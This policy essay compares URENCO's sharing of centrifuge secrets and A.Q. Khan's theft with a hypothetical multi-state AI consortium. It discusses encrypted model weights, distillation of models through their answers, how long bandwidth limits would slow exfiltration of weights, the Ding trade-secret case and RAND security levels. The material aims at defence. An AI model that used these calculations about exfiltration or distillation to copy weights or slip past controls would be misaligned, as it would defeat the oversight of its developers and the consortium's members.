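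The obvious objection is that a host can expel the supplier and keep the machines. It could reconnect the centrifuges to produce weapons-grade uranium without knowing how to make them. Good centrifuges can run for years with little maintenance, so withdrawing the supplier's technicians might have no immediate effect. Producing 25 kg of uranium enriched to 90% takes about 5,200 SWU, starting from natural uranium with tails at 0.25%. A commercial plant with a capacity of 1 million SWU a year could do that in less than two days, although rearranging the plant would take much longer.

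Inspectors can detect a seizure, but keeping the design secret does nothing to prevent one. The French and American cases do not test this objection, because both countries already had nuclear weapons and their own enrichment plants when they received the centrifuges, and both were close allies of the suppliers.

The objection matters more for the countries central to recent proposals. In spring 2025 American and Iranian negotiators, with Oman mediating, discussed a regional enrichment consortium. The Americans wanted enrichment in Iran to end, but Iran refused to let a consortium replace enrichment on its own soil. Israeli and American attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in June interrupted the talks. Since Iran already knew how to build centrifuges, sealed machines would have hidden little from it. A joint plant in Iran would have been useful mainly for bringing in foreign staff and inspectors,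 and only if it replaced national plants.

Black-box supply fits Saudi Arabia better because the country has no enrichment industry. Its energy minister said in January 2025 that the kingdom intended to enrich and sell uranium. A foreign-run plant could keep the designs from Saudi engineers, but the supplier would still have to consider what a future government might do with the machines.

South Korea has a large reactor fleet and could use the output of a commercial enrichment plant. In a joint fact sheet of November 2025, the United States supported a process leading to civil enrichment there. South Korea's advanced manufacturing would make it better able than most hosts to learn from machines on its territory or develop its own. A share in a plant abroad would reveal less to its engineers, but South Korea would depend on the host, as Eurodif's foreign partners did.

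### Sharing methods and weights

An AI consortium that copied the founders' arrangement would give every member both the model weights and the training methods. Members with enough compute and data could then work on the next model as well as run the current one.

Annex I could be a practical starting point for sharing methods. Laboratories could license their existing techniques free of charge for joint work, while the joint company owned any new ones. A strong laboratory may have little reason to join weaker partners, a problem that URENCO's founders had to a smaller degree. A royalty for past work would give it some reason to join.

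The members would need a fair way to measure each contribution. An evaluation group could train small models with and without a technique and compare the results. This would be imperfect, because some techniques work differently in larger models and others help only when combined. Ownership would also be difficult to enforce. A company can assign a patent to the consortium within six months, but its researchers would still remember much of its know-how, including which experiments failed.

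A consortium unwilling to share the weights could put encrypted copies at members' sites. This would be the closest equivalent of black-box supply, because members could run the model on their own territory but not copy it.

### What encryption protects

Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and in transit between sites, but chips need the decrypted weights to run the model. Some AI chips therefore have a protected mode that shields the weights from the computer's owner while the model is running. The chip first produces cryptographic evidence that it is genuine and running approved software. If the evidence is valid, whoever controls the decryption key sends it to the protected system, which decrypts the weights and runs the model.

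If this works as designed, the host's administrators cannot read the weights from storage or from the computer's main memory, even though they control the building. But the protection depends on the chip's design, the approved software and the people who manage the keys. A flaw in any of them could expose the weights, and a skilled attacker in physical possession of the hardware has more opportunities to find one. Encryption doesn't stop the host from cutting the power, or an authorised user from misusing the model.

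If the host seized a shared data center, the other members could control encrypted model weights more easily than they could control centrifuges. The decryption key could expire unless they renewed it, and the software could then stop the model. The host would lose the consortium's model but keep the chips, which it could use to run an open-weight model unless they also needed outside approval. A host that seized a centrifuge plant could keep enriching uranium.

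The same mechanism would weaken the promise of supply, because whoever controlled the key could disconnect a member at any time. Three members could reduce this danger by dividing the key so that any two could unlock the model together, but none could do so alone. No single government could then block the other two, though a member that quarrelled with both partners would still lose access.

The host's regulators might also want to examine a model before hospitals or public agencies used it. They could learn a good deal by testing its answers, but some safety research requires access to its internal workings. The consortium could let cleared specialists do this research in a protected facility, much as the Washington Agreement lets the NRC handle classified information.

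### Copying a model through its answers

Supplying only the output is the strictest form of sharing in uranium enrichment. A customer can measure the isotopes in its fuel, but this won't reveal what a centrifuge rotor is made of or how to manufacture it. A model's answers are different because a developer can train another model on them, a process called distillation. The developer puts questions to a capable "teacher" model and trains a "student" model to give similar answers. The student can acquire some of the teacher's abilities even though its developer never sees the teacher's weights.

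How much the student model learns depends partly on what the teacher model's interface returns. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, such as 70%, 20% and 10% for three candidates. An interface that returns these probabilities along with the text gives the student all three candidates and their ranking, instead of only the one chosen. Written-out reasoning is valuable too, because the student can learn from the steps as well as the final answer.

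In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek tested how well smaller models can learn from a larger one. It trained them on about 800,000 examples prepared with the help of R1, its large reasoning model. One of the smaller models, with 32 billion weights, scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, compared with 79.8% for R1. DeepSeek also trained the same base model by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and learns from those that succeed, but that version scored 47.0%. Learning from R1 was therefore much more effective than that attempt to develop the ability independently.

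A student may need far fewer examples. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues collected reasoning and answers for about 59,000 questions from a Google Gemini model, then selected 1,000 for training. Training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Their 32-billion-weight student solved 8 of the 30 AIME problems before training and 15 after. The Gemini model solved 18, so the student closed seven-tenths of the gap. Letting the student reason for longer raised its score to 17.

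These results probably overstate how well distillation transfers abilities in general, because both students were already capable and mathematical answers are easy to check. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues found in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) that students trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its style much better than its factual accuracy. Even successful distillation does not show the student's developer how the teacher was trained, so the developer may have to wait for a new teacher before improving the student further.

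Developers also have evidence of distillation without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax. Anthropic also says that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

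Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations, and it did not measure how much the other companies' models improved. The case is better evidence of how much effort competitors may put into distillation than of how much they gained. The controlled experiments show that the gain can be large for some abilities, but the researchers chose the questions and the student models.

A consortium would find distillation harder to detect than Anthropic did, because its members would be entitled to use the model heavily. A public service that received a million answers a day would collect 16 million in 16 days. The operator could look for suspiciously systematic questions, withhold probabilities and show only a summary of the model's reasoning. But these measures would make the model less useful for research, and a member could still save the answers from its normal work.

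Encrypting the weights at a member's site would not prevent distillation, because the site would still produce readable answers for its users. Distillation might even be easier there if the member's partners could not see the traffic. Sending usage records to all members would help them detect it, but hospitals and public agencies would have good reason to keep their questions private.

The screening procedure in the Paris agreement would not work for an AI's answers either. American officials could compare a plant's data with a list of what Europeans already knew and withhold anything new, but members of an AI consortium would be paying for answers they didn't already have.

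For most models, members could accept this leakage and let one another distil the models. This would resemble the founders' pooling of know-how, and the operator would not have to police its own owners. Models with dangerous abilities need narrower access. Members could restrict these to named users and specific tasks, and have the operator run them centrally and watch for copying. Each member would then have less control over the models it might most want in an emergency.

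## How A.Q. Khan took centrifuge designs to Pakistan

After URENCO's founders pooled their centrifuge designs, each depended on the others to keep them secret. That secrecy failed within five years of the treaty taking effect. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for a Dutch subcontractor, read German designs at Almelo in 1974. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 and set up the plant that later enriched uranium for nuclear weapons.

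### Khan's years in the Netherlands

Khan moved to Europe in 1961, studied in West Berlin and Delft, and completed a doctorate in metallurgy at Leuven in Belgium in 1972. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) dates his first job in the centrifuge industry to May of that year. His employer, FDO, was an Amsterdam laboratory that belonged to the engineering group Stork and did work for Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland (UCN), the Dutch partner in URENCO.

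Within a week Khan visited UCN's plant at Almelo, and he went back many times. According to Laufer, he had no official clearance for these visits, but his employers agreed to them. His clearance for his work in Amsterdam is less clear. Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, had to pass a security check to see information about enrichment equipment. Veerman was surprised that a foreign colleague saw it too, according to *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), an internal note of the Dutch interior ministry (BZK).

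India tested a nuclear device on 18 May 1974. In September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his services. Late that year UCN asked him to translate documents on two advanced German centrifuges, the G-1 and G-2, into Dutch. He had unsupervised access to the documents for 16 days. If these dates are right, Khan had already volunteered to help a foreign government when UCN gave him the German designs.

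Accounts differ on when Khan's employers became suspicious. Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club* reports that officials at Almelo caught him reading secret documents he had not been assigned, and quickly had him sent back to Amsterdam. The Dutch security service, the BVD, then began an inquiry and heard from neighbours that a car with diplomatic plates often came to his house. According to Laufer, Dutch intelligence began watching Khan soon after he joined FDO, because he asked technical questions unrelated to his work. Laufer dates Khan's transfer away from enrichment to October 1975, after Khan had reportedly asked suspicious questions at a trade show in Switzerland. If both accounts describe the same transfer, it happened most of a year after the translation.

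By then Pakistan was already trying to buy parts. In August 1975 a physicist at its embassy in Belgium contacted a Dutch company about equipment for controlling centrifuge motors. On 15 December Khan left for Pakistan, apparently on holiday, and did not return to his job. Argos (2004), a Dutch investigative radio programme, says he was employed until March 1976, so FDO seems to have kept him as an employee for about three months after he left.

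### Veerman's warnings

Veerman told officials in 1976 that Khan had asked him in mid-1975 to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. In 1975 Veerman twice telephoned FDO's parent company anonymously and told a director's secretary that he suspected a foreign colleague. BZK could not establish whether he named Khan. In 1976 he raised the matter only in general terms with his supervisor during a car journey, because he knew the supervisor and Khan got on well.

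The parent company's directors invited Veerman to a meeting in September 1976, when it was clear that Khan would not come back. Veerman set out his suspicions in detail, and a BVD officer attended. In mid-1977 Veerman showed FDO's management a letter in which Khan asked him to photograph classified items. According to the BVD's record of a 1979 interview with Veerman, a director asked him several times to hand over the letter, saying that it could endanger FDO if the police obtained it and that it would be better to burn it. Veerman kept the letter and later gave the originals of his correspondence to the BVD.

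FDO applied for permission to dismiss Veerman in October 1977, citing a lack of work, and he lost his job on 1 July 1978. The national ombudsman decided in 1986 that the dismissal was not directly connected with what he had told the BVD. According to a minister's answer to the Tweede Kamer (2020), the House for Whistleblowers, a Dutch public body, concluded in July 2020 that his reports had probably led FDO to change his duties and then dismiss him. It did not examine the government's conduct.

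Some of Veerman's later claims are doubtful. He spoke of about 30 interviews with the BVD and the police, but the surviving file shows three with the BVD and one with the police. The Dutch Socialist Party's *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the Islamic nuclear bomb* (2016) describes his arrest and three days of interrogation in an Amsterdam prison. The interior ministry (BZK) found a summons for him to appear as a witness on one day in February 1983, but no evidence of a longer hearing. The ministry also found no evidence of intimidation, but it was judging its own security service on incomplete records, so this is weak evidence that none occurred. The documents confirm the meeting of September 1976 and the letter from Khan.

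Acting on Veerman's first call might have stopped Khan from gathering more information and from leaving with what he had, but it would have been too late to keep the German designs from him, since he had read them months before. Dirk van Delft, who wrote a book about Veerman, doubts that taking Veerman seriously would have been enough to stop Khan, but thinks better intelligence work by the BVD could have.

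### The inquiry and the trial

The German television channel ZDF made the affair public in 1979. Dutch members of parliament asked questions in June, and the Bos working group, made up of officials from several ministries, investigated. The government sent parliament an adapted version of the group's report in February 1980. It did not publish the original until December 2005, with the names removed, according to the archive entry for the Bos working group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair* (2005).

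In February 1981 Dutch prosecutors announced a criminal investigation of Khan. They issued no arrest warrant because they considered extradition impossible, according to Kernenergie in Nederland. They also opened preliminary investigations into FDO and Van Doorne's Transmissie, a manufacturer in Tilburg.

On 14 November 1983, an Amsterdam court convicted Khan in his absence of nuclear espionage and sentenced him to four years in prison. He won an appeal in 1985 because he had not received a proper summons, so the appeal did not settle whether the evidence against him was sound. A member of parliament later said the summons had gone to the wrong address. The prosecutors did not prosecute him again because they saw no way to serve a summons on him in Pakistan. Laufer adds that they could not obtain any of the documents he had taken.

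Most of that evidence has since been lost, and only the hearing record and the judgment survive. Two of the judges who had tried the case asked to see the file in 2004, and the court could not find it. Archive inspectors thought that staff had probably destroyed it under the normal rules, though they could not rule out that someone had borrowed it and never returned it.

### Lubbers's account of the CIA

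In a 2005 radio interview, Ruud Lubbers, minister for economic affairs in 1975 and later prime minister, gave a different explanation for Khan's escape. He said he had received information in 1975 that Khan was stealing enrichment secrets, and that the CIA had asked the Dutch not to arrest him. Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request* quotes his summary of the American position: "Let him go, we will follow him and get more information."

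Lubbers was recalling events he had taken part in thirty years earlier. He was well placed to know what happened, but he had a reason to prefer this version, because his ministry was responsible for the Dutch part of URENCO. Laufer writes that American officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest Khan, but he places both occasions in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when Khan was living in Pakistan. Laufer's chronology appeared in the same year as the interview, so it may not be independent support.

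In a January 2006 debate in the Tweede Kamer, members recalled that the justice minister, Piet Hein Donner, had found no source that confirmed Lubbers's claim. His finding is limited evidence against the claim, because the criminal file was missing and a request between intelligence services might never have entered it. One member cited press reports of another version, in which Lubbers heard nothing from the CIA and assumed that he did not need to have Khan prosecuted, which would make it a Dutch decision.

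The claim is plausible, but no documents support it. If true, it would explain why the Dutch let Khan leave, but not how he came to be alone with the German designs. It would also make the Dutch government's silence towards its partners harder to excuse, since ministers would have known of the theft while Khan was still in the country.

### How the secrecy rules failed

Annex II of the Treaty of Almelo, in the text published by the UK government, left security to the individual states but set a minimum. Each state had to protect shared secrets as it protected its own of the same grade, and at least as strictly as the standards the three had agreed. Each also had to name one agency to run security on its territory. The Joint Committee could ask these agencies for reports to check that the arrangements worked.

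The Netherlands failed in its duty to protect shared secrets. FDO and UCN let Khan visit Almelo repeatedly without clearance for the site, and UCN left him alone with a partner's designs. Annex II does not contain the agreed minimum standards, so its text does not show whether the Dutch rules were too weak or the companies ignored adequate ones. Laurens Jan Brinkhorst, the economic affairs minister in 2006, told the Tweede Kamer that centrifuge technology had not been secret until the early 1970s and that nobody had considered it a proliferation danger. His account may describe attitudes inside the companies, but it is a poor defence of the government, which in 1970 had signed a treaty with a secrecy annex and an article meant to keep the technology out of weapons programmes.

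Khan bypassed the rule that visitors to restricted areas needed accreditation from their own state. The rule suited visits between countries, such as a British engineer's trip to Almelo. Khan worked for a Dutch contractor to the Dutch plant, so his visits crossed no border and in practice his employer's consent was enough. Read literally, the rule should have kept him out, because Pakistan had no agency under the treaty that could accredit him.

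The rule on reporting losses probably didn't work either. If a state lost secrets that a partner had sent it, or had reasonable grounds to suspect a loss, it had to tell the partner's agency without delay. If the secrets came from joint work, it had to tell the Joint Committee. The BVD heard Veerman's detailed suspicions in September 1976. In January 1980 a British member of parliament asked why the Dutch had waited four years to inform London. Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, neither confirmed nor disputed the figure, according to Hansard (1980). She said the Dutch report examined how far officials had understood the significance of Khan's activities, and that she had made her concern "very clear" to the Dutch prime minister.

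Under Annex II, if the Dutch believed that Khan had seen only designs sent by West Germany, they owed immediate notice to West Germany alone. A better rule would have required them to warn both partners, since British designs might have been exposed through the same companies.

The treaty allowed only the state where the loss occurred to investigate and prosecute. The other two could submit evidence and had a right to learn the outcome. This rule was followed, but an error over the summons ended the Dutch case, and the treaty provided for no other prosecution, although West Germany had lost designs as well. Giving all three states the right to prosecute would have allowed a second attempt but would not have brought Khan back from Pakistan.

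Annex II had no common procedure for deciding whom a subcontractor could employ on shared technology. West Germany had no say in FDO's choice of staff, and its officials could not inspect FDO or UCN. The Joint Committee could call for reports, but a report from the Dutch agency would contain only what the agency already knew. The annex also did not require companies to pass on warnings from their own employees. The Treaty of Cardiff later filled part of the gap by requiring unanimous consent for citizens of other countries.

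The founders began to tighten security only after the affair became public. Britain raised the affair with its partners in 1979. The Joint Committee ordered a review of procedures that June and then kept the matter under close review, according to Hansard (1979). In February 1980 the British energy secretary wrote to the Dutch economic affairs minister about further action. According to Hansard for March 1980, the Dutch government said it deeply regretted the affair and would do its utmost to prevent a repetition.

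### What Khan took

Khan brought Pakistan knowledge of the designs, a list of suppliers and his own experience. The evidence is strongest for the list of suppliers. Laufer says Khan left with contact details for nearly 100 companies that made centrifuge parts or materials. According to a Dutch official cited by Time, Khan compiled a list of suppliers from papers at Almelo and sent it to Islamabad, where officials turned it into a shopping list. They then bought the items one at a time through agents and dummy companies.

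Sources disagree more about whether Khan took design drawings. Laufer says Khan copied blueprints. Brinkhorst told parliament in 2006 that Khan had "probably" taken none, and that no sign of such a theft had emerged since 1979. A member replied that international inspectors had reportedly found matching drawings in Iran. Brinkhorst was a minister defending his country's record, and his claim is hard to reconcile with what Pakistan built. Laufer traces Pakistan's first centrifuge, the P-1, to the German G-1, and its successor, the P-2, to the G-2. Khan could have copied some details into notes instead of taking the original drawings, but Pakistan still gained the designs.

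Khan may also have seen newer designs. The secret Dutch report of July 1979, which Argos obtained, concluded that he could have gathered all the centrifuge knowledge held at FDO. This probably included drawings for the 4M, the most modern Dutch model in 1979. Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch group that campaigns against the arms trade, cites experts who thought that parts of the P-1 resembled the 4M. The resemblance is weak evidence of copying, especially as the partners had been exchanging designs. But the version of the report sent to parliament did not mention the 4M, so parliament judged the damage without knowing how far it might extend.

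Khan's experience is the hardest of the three to measure. He had spent three and a half years among centrifuge designers and parts manufacturers, and he knew whom to ask when something did not work. His letters to Veerman show that he still needed information after he left. Brinkhorst observed in the 2006 debate that governments find it far harder to control what people know than to license exports of goods.

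### What Pakistan still had to build

Pakistan needed working machines, a plant to hold them and staff to run it. Khan joined the country's atomic energy commission in 1976 but quarrelled with its leaders. That July, Bhutto gave him control of the enrichment programme, and he founded a separate laboratory for it.

The laboratory relied heavily on foreign parts. According to an American diplomatic cable held by the National Security Archive, Van Doorne supplied 6,200 steel tubes to Pakistan in 1976 without an export licence. The Dutch report mentioned such a delivery without naming the company, which a law student at Tilburg identified. FDO's former lawyer says the firm was also investigated for sending parts to Pakistan at Khan's request. Dutch prosecutors brought two supply cases to court, which resulted in an acquittal in 1984 and a conviction.

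Pakistan first enriched uranium on 4 April 1978. That was about three and a half years after Khan translated the German documents and less than two years and four months after he left the Netherlands. Pakistan did not produce enough highly enriched uranium for one weapon until the mid-1980s, about a decade after his departure. Going from a working centrifuge to a weapon's worth of uranium takes a long time because one machine does very little of the enrichment required.

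Pakistan still had to buy materials abroad in the 1980s. In September 1985 its agents were trying to obtain aluminium centrifuge tubes in West Germany, according to the Wilson Center's *Department of State Telegram 287763 to Embassy Bonn* (1985). A bomb also required more than enriched uranium. Pakistan's atomic energy commission, competing with Khan, developed the country's first generation of weapons, and Khan obtained plans for a Chinese weapon in the early 1980s.

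### Sales to Iran, Libya and North Korea

Khan's network of suppliers kept working after Pakistan had its plant. By the mid-1980s he was reportedly ordering twice as many parts as the national programme needed. Western intelligence services seem not to have noticed that he had become an exporter, which weakens the case for the strategy of watching him that Lubbers attributed to the CIA.

From about 1989 to 1995, Khan's network reportedly sent Iran more than 2,000 centrifuge parts and sub-assemblies, though Pakistan's government maintained that the transfers ended in 1991. Starting in 1997, Libya received 20 complete centrifuges and parts for 200 more, and it later ordered parts for 10,000 of a newer model. Khan reportedly earned over $100 million from the Libyan sales. North Korea probably obtained centrifuges and drawings, perhaps in exchange for missile technology, but the evidence for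 this is much weaker.

In October 2003 officials intercepted a ship carrying parts for 1,000 centrifuges to Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December and disclosed its suppliers. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, said he had acted on his own initiative, and received a pardon. The Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets* reported that, before his confession, the Dutch government had told parliament that the technology had apparently reached Libya and North Korea. The article cited officials who said URENCO was not implicated.

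In December 2005, a Dutch court convicted one of Khan's helpers, a Dutch businessman and close friend named Slebos, of export offences. It gave him a light sentence of a year in prison, with eight months suspended, and a €100,000 fine. Members of parliament complained that he had been supplying Khan for about thirty years.

### Did the consortium cause the leak?

Khan might well have stolen centrifuge secrets if URENCO had never existed. The Netherlands had its own programme, and a purely Dutch project could have hired FDO, which could have hired Khan and given him much the same chance to learn about Dutch designs and suppliers. Any national programme can also suffer from poor vetting, careless supervision and a company that ignores a warning.

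But a purely Dutch programme would not have had the G-1 and G-2 documents, or needed anyone to translate them. Khan had access to them because West Germany had shared them. If Laufer is right about the origins of the P-1 and P-2, both of the centrifuges that Pakistan later exported came from West Germany rather than the Netherlands, where Khan worked. If the P-1 owed more to Dutch work, the sharing of designs mattered less for Pakistan's first machine, though it would still explain how Pakistan got the second.

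Pooling designs raises the risk that each country's designs will leak. Suppose that each of three countries has a 5% chance of a serious leak over ten years, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, whether or not they share designs. Without sharing, German designs can leak only from Germany, so the risk to them is 5%. If all three countries hold them, a leak in any country can expose them, and the risk rises to 14%. To bring it back to 5%, each country would have to cut its own risk to about 1.7%.

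The percentages are invented, but they show why minimum standards matter more in a consortium than in a national programme. Each partner has to be about three times as safe as it would need to be alone, and it has to trust the others to be equally careful. Joint supervision could in principle ensure that care, because partners have a strong reason to check on one another. Before 1979, URENCO's founders had shared their secrets without giving themselves enough power to make those checks. States that pool model weights or training methods would face the same problem.

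The consortium increased what Khan could steal, though it was not the reason he could steal it. Article VI also bound the three governments "jointly and separately" to keep the technology out of new nuclear weapons programmes, so Britain and West Germany shared responsibility for preventing leaks from a Dutch laboratory they could not inspect.

### Could Pakistan have managed without Khan?

Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly every state could build a basic centrifuge without outside help. He thinks the simple machines of the 1960s are enough for a weapons programme and need no materials that export controls can block. He draws on the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries and on declassified American and British government studies. Because secret centrifuge plants are also very hard to detect, he concludes that policies should concentrate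 on why states want nuclear weapons.

If Kemp is right, Khan saved Pakistan time but did not determine whether it would succeed. The order of events fits this view, since Khan made his offer four months after India's test. Bhutto was willing to give the enrichment programme its own laboratory, and a government that committed might have funded a slower programme too.

Kemp's critics can accept that states can develop centrifuges alone. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jenkins calls Kemp's article well researched and thinks its conclusion deserves serious debate. But he points out that the American nuclear community has argued since 1945 over whether to restrict the supply of technology or reduce the demand for weapons, and he doubts that one article will settle the argument.

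A government that can build a centrifuge may still not know how long it will take. Pakistan had a working machine little more than two years after Khan's return. West Germany had worked on centrifuges since the 1950s and was still developing them when it signed the treaty in 1970. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of the theft, because the Germans wanted a machine cheap enough to sell enrichment commercially, whereas Pakistan could accept one that was expensive and unreliable. Even so, a programme without designs or suppliers would have had to discover by experiment much of what Khan already knew.

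The buyers' behaviour is also evidence that the theft mattered. Iran and Libya paid millions of dollars for parts that, on Kemp's argument, they could have learned to make or do without. An earlier article, *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp 2008), traces the technology from the Netherlands to Pakistan and on to Libya, Iran and North Korea. This history is compatible with Kemp's later argument, which is about how centrifuges could have spread, but the actual route began with a leak that better security might have prevented.

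Laufer's chronology records deliveries to Libya over six years but no enrichment, so buying parts evidently did not give Libya the ability to use them. This supports Kemp's doubts that controlling equipment is the key to stopping proliferation, but it also suggests that some governments could not easily build a centrifuge plant on their own.

Reducing the demand for weapons also has a weakness, which is that political pressure can give way to other interests. The United States cut off economic and military aid to Pakistan in April 1979, after it learned of Khan's plant. But the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and the United States then needed Pakistan too much to impose serious penalties.

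The theft probably saved Pakistan several years, though nobody can say how many, and it gave Khan a tested product to sell. As Kemp argues, secrecy could not have kept centrifuges from a determined state for ever. But delay still has value, because a government can lose power or change its mind in the meantime, and its neighbours have more time to negotiate.

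## Protecting AI models in a cluster run by several states

Pakistan needed years to turn the designs Khan stole into enriched uranium, whereas someone who stole a finished AI model from a joint cluster could be running it within days. The members would have much less time to respond than URENCO's founders had, so they would depend more on preventing theft.

### What an insider could take

A joint cluster would hold model weights, the methods used to train them, designs for the data centre and perhaps its chips, and the members' data. The danger from a theft depends largely on how long the material takes to copy and how much work remains before the thief can use it. The entries below are rough estimates, except for Khan's 16 days, which comes from a real theft.

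| What the thief takes | Time to copy | Work left before it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge drawings | 16 days alone with the documents, in Khan's case | Years of manufacturing, testing and building |
| Model weights | Hours on a fast connection, months on a slow one | Days, if the thief has enough chips |
| Training methods | Minutes or hours for documents | Months of training on a large cluster |
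| Chip and data-centre designs | Minutes or hours | Years |
| Members' own data | Minutes to days | Almost none |

Training methods most closely resemble centrifuge drawings, because a thief still has to build something with them. They are also hard to keep secret. The American research organisation RAND points out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a model's architecture, its structure before training, is small enough for an engineer to memorise and take away. Many researchers and engineers need to know it for their work.

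If a consortium bought its chips from Nvidia, thieves could steal its detailed knowledge of how to connect and run them, but not the chip designs, which it would not have. That knowledge is valuable to anyone building a rival cluster. Stolen member data could do harm soonest, because a thief needs no special hardware to read patient records or plans of a power grid. The member that supplied the data could not make it secret again.

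### How long a model takes to copy

A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) a second would transfer it in 8,000 seconds, about 2.2 hours. At 1 megabit (a million bits) a second, the transfer would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. Storing each weight in two bytes would double both times.

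For this reason RAND suggests physical limits on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. The cluster could still serve its members under such a limit, because written answers are small. A connection of 1 megabit a second can carry about 2.7 million 4-kilobyte answers a day. Images, video and large software projects would need more capacity, so the operator would have to raise the limit or serve them from a separate system with less sensitive models.

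The network limit gives the operator time to notice a theft, but only if someone is watching for one. If ordinary answers used nine-tenths of the connection, copying the weights out through the rest would take about two and a half years. The operator would also have to control the storage devices that staff carry in and out, because the limit does not apply to them.

Documents are much harder to protect by limiting outbound bandwidth. At 100 kilobytes a page, 14,000 pages would total 1.4 gigabytes, which a thief could send out in about three hours even at 1 megabit a second. A consortium could therefore slow the theft of its weights but leave its training methods almost as exposed as before.

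Having several sites complicates the limit on outgoing data, because members would want to move weights between sites without waiting three months. Members could link the sites with fast private connections and apply the limit wherever data leaves the cluster. Every site would then need the same limit, since a thief with access to all of them could use the fastest way out.

The thief also needs compute to run the model. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights of a one-terabyte model takes at least 13 chips. A government or sizeable company could buy or rent that many. In 2024 RAND estimated the cost of running a model at less than half a cent for about 750 words, so a million answers of that length would have cost under $5,000. Serving a whole country would take many more chips, but using the model for a few attacks would not.

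Stolen weights lose value as open-weight models catch up, but a thief could use the stolen model in an attack before then.

### The theft at Google

RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked and the developer permanently lost control of them. The case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, concerned cluster technology rather than weights.

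Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the systems that connect thousands of AI chips. On 21 May 2022 he began uploading work files to his personal account, according to The Wire China, a magazine that reported on his trial. By December 2023 he had uploaded more than 14,000 pages, and prosecutors said 2,425 of them contained trade secrets. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage And Theft* says the secrets covered Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics chips, a network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together.

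Google first noticed suspicious uploads in early December 2023, more than 18 months after they began, and found 66 files. An investigator questioned Ding by video on 8 December, and Ding denied having another job. But he had founded a company in Shanghai, Zhisuan, and had presented it to investors in Beijing the month before. Ding signed a statement saying he had deleted any confidential files, and the investigator closed the case.

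In late December, an outsider told Google about the Beijing presentation. The Wire China reports that Google suspended Ding's access within an hour and found hundreds of uploaded files when it examined his activity. Google referred the case to the FBI on 5 January 2024. Agents searched his home on 6 January, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing.

Google's software tracked about six million uploads and downloads a day, and that data could have exposed Ding sooner. The investigator found part of the theft but accepted Ding's assurance about the rest. The Dutch reacted much more slowly to Veerman's detailed warning in 1976, but both cases show that an employer can receive a good warning and still fail to find out how much was taken.

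In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions but let the trade-secret convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). For economic espionage, American law requires proof that the thief intended or knew that his conduct would benefit a foreign government, and the judge found too little evidence of that.

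On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports restitution of over $189,000 and a fine of $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) puts the fine at $2,500. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges.

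After the dismissal, the US government still imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three related firms on 19 October, Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. However, The Wire China says Ding signed an agreement in November 2023 to give MiraclePlus 7% of Zhisuan.

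The files probably would not have let Ding rebuild Google's system. An expert witness for the defence called it "very implausible" that anyone could replicate even parts of it from the 105 alleged trade secrets. He was appearing for one side, but the reactions of Chinese companies also suggest that replication would have been difficult. One employer worried that Google's engineers might not adapt elsewhere because its infrastructure was so specialised. An investor who turned down an earlier version of the Zhisuan project wanted more detail on how it would work. Ding's lawyers say Zhisuan is now defunct.

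Ding had also planned to take knowledge, which no limit on files could stop. When a Chinese business partner asked in 2022 whether Google's internal library was confidential, Ding replied that the documents were, but that knowledge was not once a person had left the job. Someone who stole a trained model's weights would need much less of this knowledge, because they could use the model without rebuilding the cluster that trained it.

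### Security levels

The 2024 RAND report also set out five security levels for organisations that hold model weights. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on the highest level, summarised them in her talk *Security*. Level 1 can stop amateurs. Level 3 is meant to stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and Level 5 is meant to stop a state that has made the organisation a priority target.

RAND recommended several measures, most of which it thought laboratories could adopt within about a year. They included keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, giving fewer people access to the weights, and running programmes to detect insider threats. Level 5 would require much stricter limits on access and a different approach to building data centres. In 2024, RAND considered it infeasible to protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, and thought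 the necessary measures might take five years to develop and install.

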